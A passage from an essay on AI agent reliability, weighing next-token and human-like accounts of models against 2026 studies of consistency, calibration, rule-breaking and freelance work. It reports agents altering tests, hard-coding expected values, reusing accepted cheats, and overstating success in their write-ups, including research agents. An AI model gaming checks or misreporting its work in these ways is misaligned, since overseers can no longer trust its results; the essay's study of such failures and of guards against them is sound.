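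*Neural Thickets* (2026) finds that networks specialised in various tasks are common among those with weights close to a pretrained network's. Its training method makes random changes to the pretrained weights, keeps the changes that score well, and combines the resulting models' answers. If random changes can find useful specialists, pretraining must have left the network very near to them.

The weights provide weaker evidence. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that a very simple part of the change reinforcement learning makes to the weights accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This part has rank 1, meaning that each table of weight changes is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. This suggests that the training redirects existing abilities more than it builds new ones, although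 a simple change to a network can have complicated effects on a long attempt at a task.

However, repeated selection can produce solutions that the base model would almost never have reached, by making steps it could already take more likely. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It would produce the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, so a trainer that scored only complete solutions would almost certainly never see one. If the trainer instead scores each step and raises every chance to 90%, the model completes the solution 35% of the time.

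This fits the finding in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that reward can teach behaviours the model had almost no chance of producing at first, if feedback comes often enough. It also explains why studies disagree about whether training selects existing behaviours or adds new ones. Researchers who count single steps will find that training selected existing ones, while those who count complete solutions may find that it added new ones.

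If reward mostly selects among behaviours the model learned in pretraining, the next-token description still helps us predict which failures are possible. Programmers have written plenty about skipping a failing test or hard-coding an expected value, so a pretrained model can do both. A developer could look for future problems by sampling the model thousands of times before reinforcement learning and studying its rarest behaviour. If reward also builds new strategies, that search will miss some of them, and human text becomes a poorer guide the longer training continues. Either way, we can't predict from pretraining how often a failure will happen, because reward can raise the rate of the same cheat from 1% to 93% or eliminate it.

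### Which failures each description anticipates

Altered tests favour the reward description most clearly. The other common failures divide less neatly:

| Failure | If the agent continues likely text | If the agent does what earned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tests | Rare, unless the context contains examples | Common where altered tests passed in training and honest work often failed |
| Overstated success | Likely, since reports of success usually follow descriptions of work | Likely if graders believed the reports, or if confident reports accompanied good scores |
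| Invented facts | Likely for facts that the training text rarely mentions | Likely if a wrong answer cost no more than "I don't know" |
| Copied errors | More likely as errors accumulate in the context | Less likely if training rewarded correct final answers |

Both descriptions predict that agents will overstate their success, so observing this doesn't favour either. To separate them, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks with different graders. The first copy's grader would read the agent's report, while the second's would check the work and penalise false claims. If the reward description is right, the second copy should overstate its success much less. If both copies overstate it equally, habits from human text are the better explanation.

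We need both descriptions to explain why models invent facts, because pretraining affects which facts a model lacks and the scoring affects whether it guesses. The next-token description works best for copied errors, although thinking models avoided them in the running-sum task.

The remedies differ too. To guard against altered tests, someone can keep a copy of the tests where the agent can't write to it, and run that copy after the agent finishes. This also exposes a false claim that the tests passed. It won't catch an invented fact in the documentation unless a test depends on that fact.

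## Reliability as measured across agents

Keeping a copy of the tests where an agent can't change it guards against one kind of failure. A company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised also needs to know whether the agent would treat the same request the same way tomorrow and whether it can tell when it has made a mistake, and an average success rate doesn't measure either.

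Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured these properties separately in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They took their categories from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to show how a system fails as well as how often. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it copes when a tool fails, data arrives in a new format or a user words a request differently. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks such as prompt injection.

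### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

An agent's score on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers average this score over all the tasks in a benchmark.

Imagine an erratic agent with an 80% chance of success on every task. Its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A steady agent also succeeds 80% of the time overall, but it always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest. If we run each agent five times on every task, and the erratic agent's runs are independent, we should expect these results:

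| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 33% | 80% |

A mathematician with a proof checker would prefer the erratic agent, and a customer service department the steady one.

Five runs are too few to measure consistency precisely, and they make agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of succeeding at every task should score 0, but over five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because it would sometimes get mostly successes or mostly failures by luck.

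### Why repeated runs differ

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was one part of GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing and handling files. The second was τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys.

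Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could complete a task often failed at it on another attempt.

The runs differed even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Calling a model a next-token predictor suggests random sampling as an obvious cause of such differences, and temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so two runs on identical input should produce identical text.

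One likely cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the system picks, and the runs can then diverge widely. The agents' surroundings can vary too, since web pages change and τ-bench's simulated customer may phrase a reply differently.

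Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the non-thinking models in the study fully consistent, so random sampling wasn't the only cause of their inconsistency. Sampling may still explain some of the thinking models' inconsistency, because users can't set their temperature.

If the model were like a smart, motivated human, as Piper describes it, we would expect more consistency than the researchers found. A person who can rebook a flight today can normally do it tomorrow. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not test people, and people would remember their previous attempts.

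Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Suppose an agent looks up the customer, searches for flights and books one, but in another run it searches for flights, looks up the customer and then books. Both runs use the same actions equally often, so the agent scores 1 for its mix of actions. It scores only 0.33 for their sequence, because two of the three steps differ. This pattern doesn't support either description over the other, since people also vary the order of their work. The order often makes no difference, but an agent that opens an account before checking the customer's identity has created a risk even if the end result is correct.

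Computation also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA, where Gemini and many of the Claude models took far more actions on harder questions than on easy ones. That resembles the persistence we would expect from Piper's description, but it makes costs hard to budget for.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. The formula for outcome consistency could also explain the result, since a weak model can get a high score by failing every time. If a model's chance of success on a task rises from 5% to 60%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.81 to 0.04, although it has become much more useful.

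### Failed tools and reworded requests

To test robustness, the researchers injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. Most models did nearly as well as without the faults. Piper's description predicts this, since a sensible person tries again after a timeout. Someone who expected a model to continue whatever was in its context might have predicted that it would treat the error as the tool's answer, or keep failing.

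However, the agent had to handle faults in far fewer than 20% of calls. According to the paper's pseudocode, the software around the agent first retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls reached the agent as faults. An agent that made 20 calls would have had a 65% chance of seeing no faults. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents recover well from technical failures.

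Changes in format, such as renaming a database field or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM, also had little effect on most models.

Agents had more trouble when the request was reworded. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost a lot. The researchers think accuracy fell less on τ-bench because an agent can do only a few things with an airline booking. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different web search.

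This counts in favour of the next-token description, because a model's probabilities depend on the exact words it receives, and against Piper's, because a person would hardly do worse work after reading "pls" instead of "please". But some of the rewritten requests may have changed the task. In the paper's example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one rewritten version asks about Paris, which is easier. Other versions may have left out a detail and made the task harder. The only filtering the researchers describe removed stray formatting and very short texts.

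### Asking an agent how sure it is

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then measured the ratings' calibration and their discrimination, which is whether an agent gives higher ratings to the tasks it completed than to the ones it failed. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and answers 70 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help anyone decide which results to check.

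Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, all the agents were still severely overconfident, though the newer Claude models were somewhat less so. Part of the apparent overconfidence in earlier τ-bench results came from the faulty tasks, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

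Discrimination improved less. On GAIA it hardly changed, and some of the newest models were worse than older ones. On τ-bench it generally rose, but for most models, accepting only the most confident results still worked no better than picking results at random. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, it worked modestly better than random.

A company needs an agent with good discrimination to decide which cases its staff should handle. Rabanser and colleagues discuss Air Canada's website chatbot, which told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy did not allow this. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. A chatbot that could identify its less reliable answers could have passed the question to an employee.

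In The Argument, Piper writes that Claude can notice a mistake and change course. The τ-bench results cast doubt on whether this describes agents in general. In Piper's example, Claude fixed a video game after she told it the game had crashed, so it did not have to notice the problem itself.

The next-token description does slightly better here. A base model's token probabilities can be well calibrated, but an agent's confidence rating is more text that it writes after the task. People who have just finished a job usually sound confident about it, so a model that learned from their writing might too. But people are often overconfident, so agents' overconfidence doesn't count strongly against Piper's description. We couldn't have predicted from either description that calibration would improve while discrimination on GAIA stayed the same.

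### Fewer broken rules

GPT-4o also judged whether agents had broken rules. On τ-bench, for example, an agent had to confirm the customer's identity, charge the correct amount and resist pressure to make exceptions. Recent leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

Differences in training probably explain the improvement. Piper's description fits newer models better than older ones, although a careful person would check the amount of a refund.

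The researchers report that most violations were of low or moderate severity, but this result depends partly on how they defined the levels. They told GPT-4o to rate errors from 0 to 10 and to treat 6 to 8, the range for exposing personal data, as high severity, but they counted that range as medium in the final calculation.

Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

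An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, while one that commits the most serious kind (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. Most airlines would prefer the first agent, even though its score is lower.

### How much reliability improved in 24 months

The researchers' overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety. Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but the reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small gains on GAIA. METR's time horizons grew many times over in roughly the same period, so agents became able to do much longer tasks without becoming much more consistent at the tasks in this study.

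The individual measurements are more informative than this average. Several of the robustness scores were already close to their maximum, so they could rise only slightly. Outcome consistency can fall when a model starts to succeed at tasks it used to fail. Predictability can rise just because a model succeeds more often. The researchers measure it with the Brier score, which they calculate as 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result. If an agent always gives its average success rate as its confidence, it scores 0.75 when it succeeds half the time and 0.91 when it succeeds 90% of the time, even though its confidence is the same for successes and failures.

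The study also covers only two benchmarks and uses one agent program for each. Commercial programs such as Claude Code might have made the same models more or less reliable. For these reasons, the slow rise in the average doesn't show that agents in general have reached a plateau. The low consistency on repeated tasks is stronger evidence, because it appeared in all 15 models on both benchmarks.

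The researchers accept that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, since an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent. But they say that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways.

### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They divided errors into two parts:

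error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, which stays the same when the model repeats the task, and variance is the random part. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

On a pass-or-fail test with success probability p, the average error is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). The erratic agent described above has a total error of 0.2, made up of 0.04 bias² and 0.16 variance, so 80% of its error is random. All of the steady agent's error is systematic.

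The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times on most tasks. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions and repairs to real software. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain why longer attempts have more random error. To check, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Long attempts were about as accurate as short ones, but more of their error was random. This doesn't prove that length causes randomness, since a confused model may ramble and answer unpredictably. When the researchers gave models more room to reason, the random share fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that unusual length more often indicates a problem than causes one.

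Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions a smaller share of their errors was random. On the hardest questions, the random share tended to rise with size, although that trend was noisy. On pass-or-fail tests, some increase in the random share follows from how it is calculated. If a model's chance of passing each test rises from 20% to 80%, the random share of its error also rises from 20% to 80%, even though it fails only a quarter as often.

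In another, more direct test of next-token training, researchers trained small transformers to imitate, token by token, an algorithm that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. When the transformers then continued from their own output, the random share of their error grew with every step. The more careful version of LeCun's argument predicts this kind of drift, since the models had trained only on correct steps. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but systematic error fell much faster with size than random error did.

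Random errors are easier to fix than systematic ones. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. However, averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks can support only part of this conclusion because, by their own account, the scoring matched what people wanted. They expect systematic errors to dominate where it doesn't. Cheating is one such error. In Vaid's main experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat used it very consistently.

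### Freelance projects

Benchmarks like GAIA use short tasks with answers that a program can check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Most were jobs that freelancers had already done, and half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's instructions and files. Three people compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

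In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of submissions across all agents, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted or empty files in 18%. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The researchers think many of the failures occurred because agents couldn't check their own work, especially when it was visual or interactive.

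A smart person with no training in animation might also make a poor video, but would be very unlikely to send a client only eight seconds of it. Piper's description was therefore a bad guide to this kind of work in late 2025. The next-token description might seem a better guide, because an agent that only produced plausible-looking output could easily deliver an empty file.

Thirteen months later, the best score was more than 16 times as high. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. All of these models still write one token at a time, so that isn't what kept the scores near zero in 2025. Piper's description is now a better guide than it was, but a client who relied on it would still expect acceptable work far too often.

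The index measures success and gives little information about the other aspects of reliability. Evaluators judge one submission per project, so we can't tell whether Fable 5.2 would complete the same 41% of projects if it tried again. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team.

### Research agents that overstated their results

It is harder for a client to notice that a research report exaggerates than that a video is too short. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026, agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither model had seen the human method, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer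 models that already knew of the method did better, but did not fully solve the task.

The low scores mainly show that inventing a method is hard. The overstatement is a failure of predictability, because a reader who trusted the reports would have expected too much of the methods. It is weak evidence for choosing between the rival descriptions, since a smart, motivated human researcher may also oversell a disappointing result.

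AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research use narrow, easily verified tasks. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. High scores on verifiable tasks may therefore overstate how well agents do when nobody can check the answer automatically.

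### Twice as much code

In most companies, agents work with people who can catch their mistakes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

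Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The researchers can't attribute the whole increase to AI. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, they estimate that each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, while the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If AI-written code had been much less dependable, the company should have had to undo more of it. Someone who expected errors to multiply with length would probably also have predicted more reversals. Piper's description fits the result well.

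But the result reflects the reliability of a whole system, in which developers chose what to submit and other people and programs reviewed it. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time can be a good assistant under those conditions and still be unfit to work alone. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. AI raised output much less in its older code.

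Reversals are also a crude measure of quality, because developers often fix a defect without undoing the change that caused it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones from AI-written code, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

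Human review did not keep up with the extra code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. As people read a smaller share of the changes, the quality of the company's code will depend more on the agents that write and review it, and those agents may miss the same mistakes.
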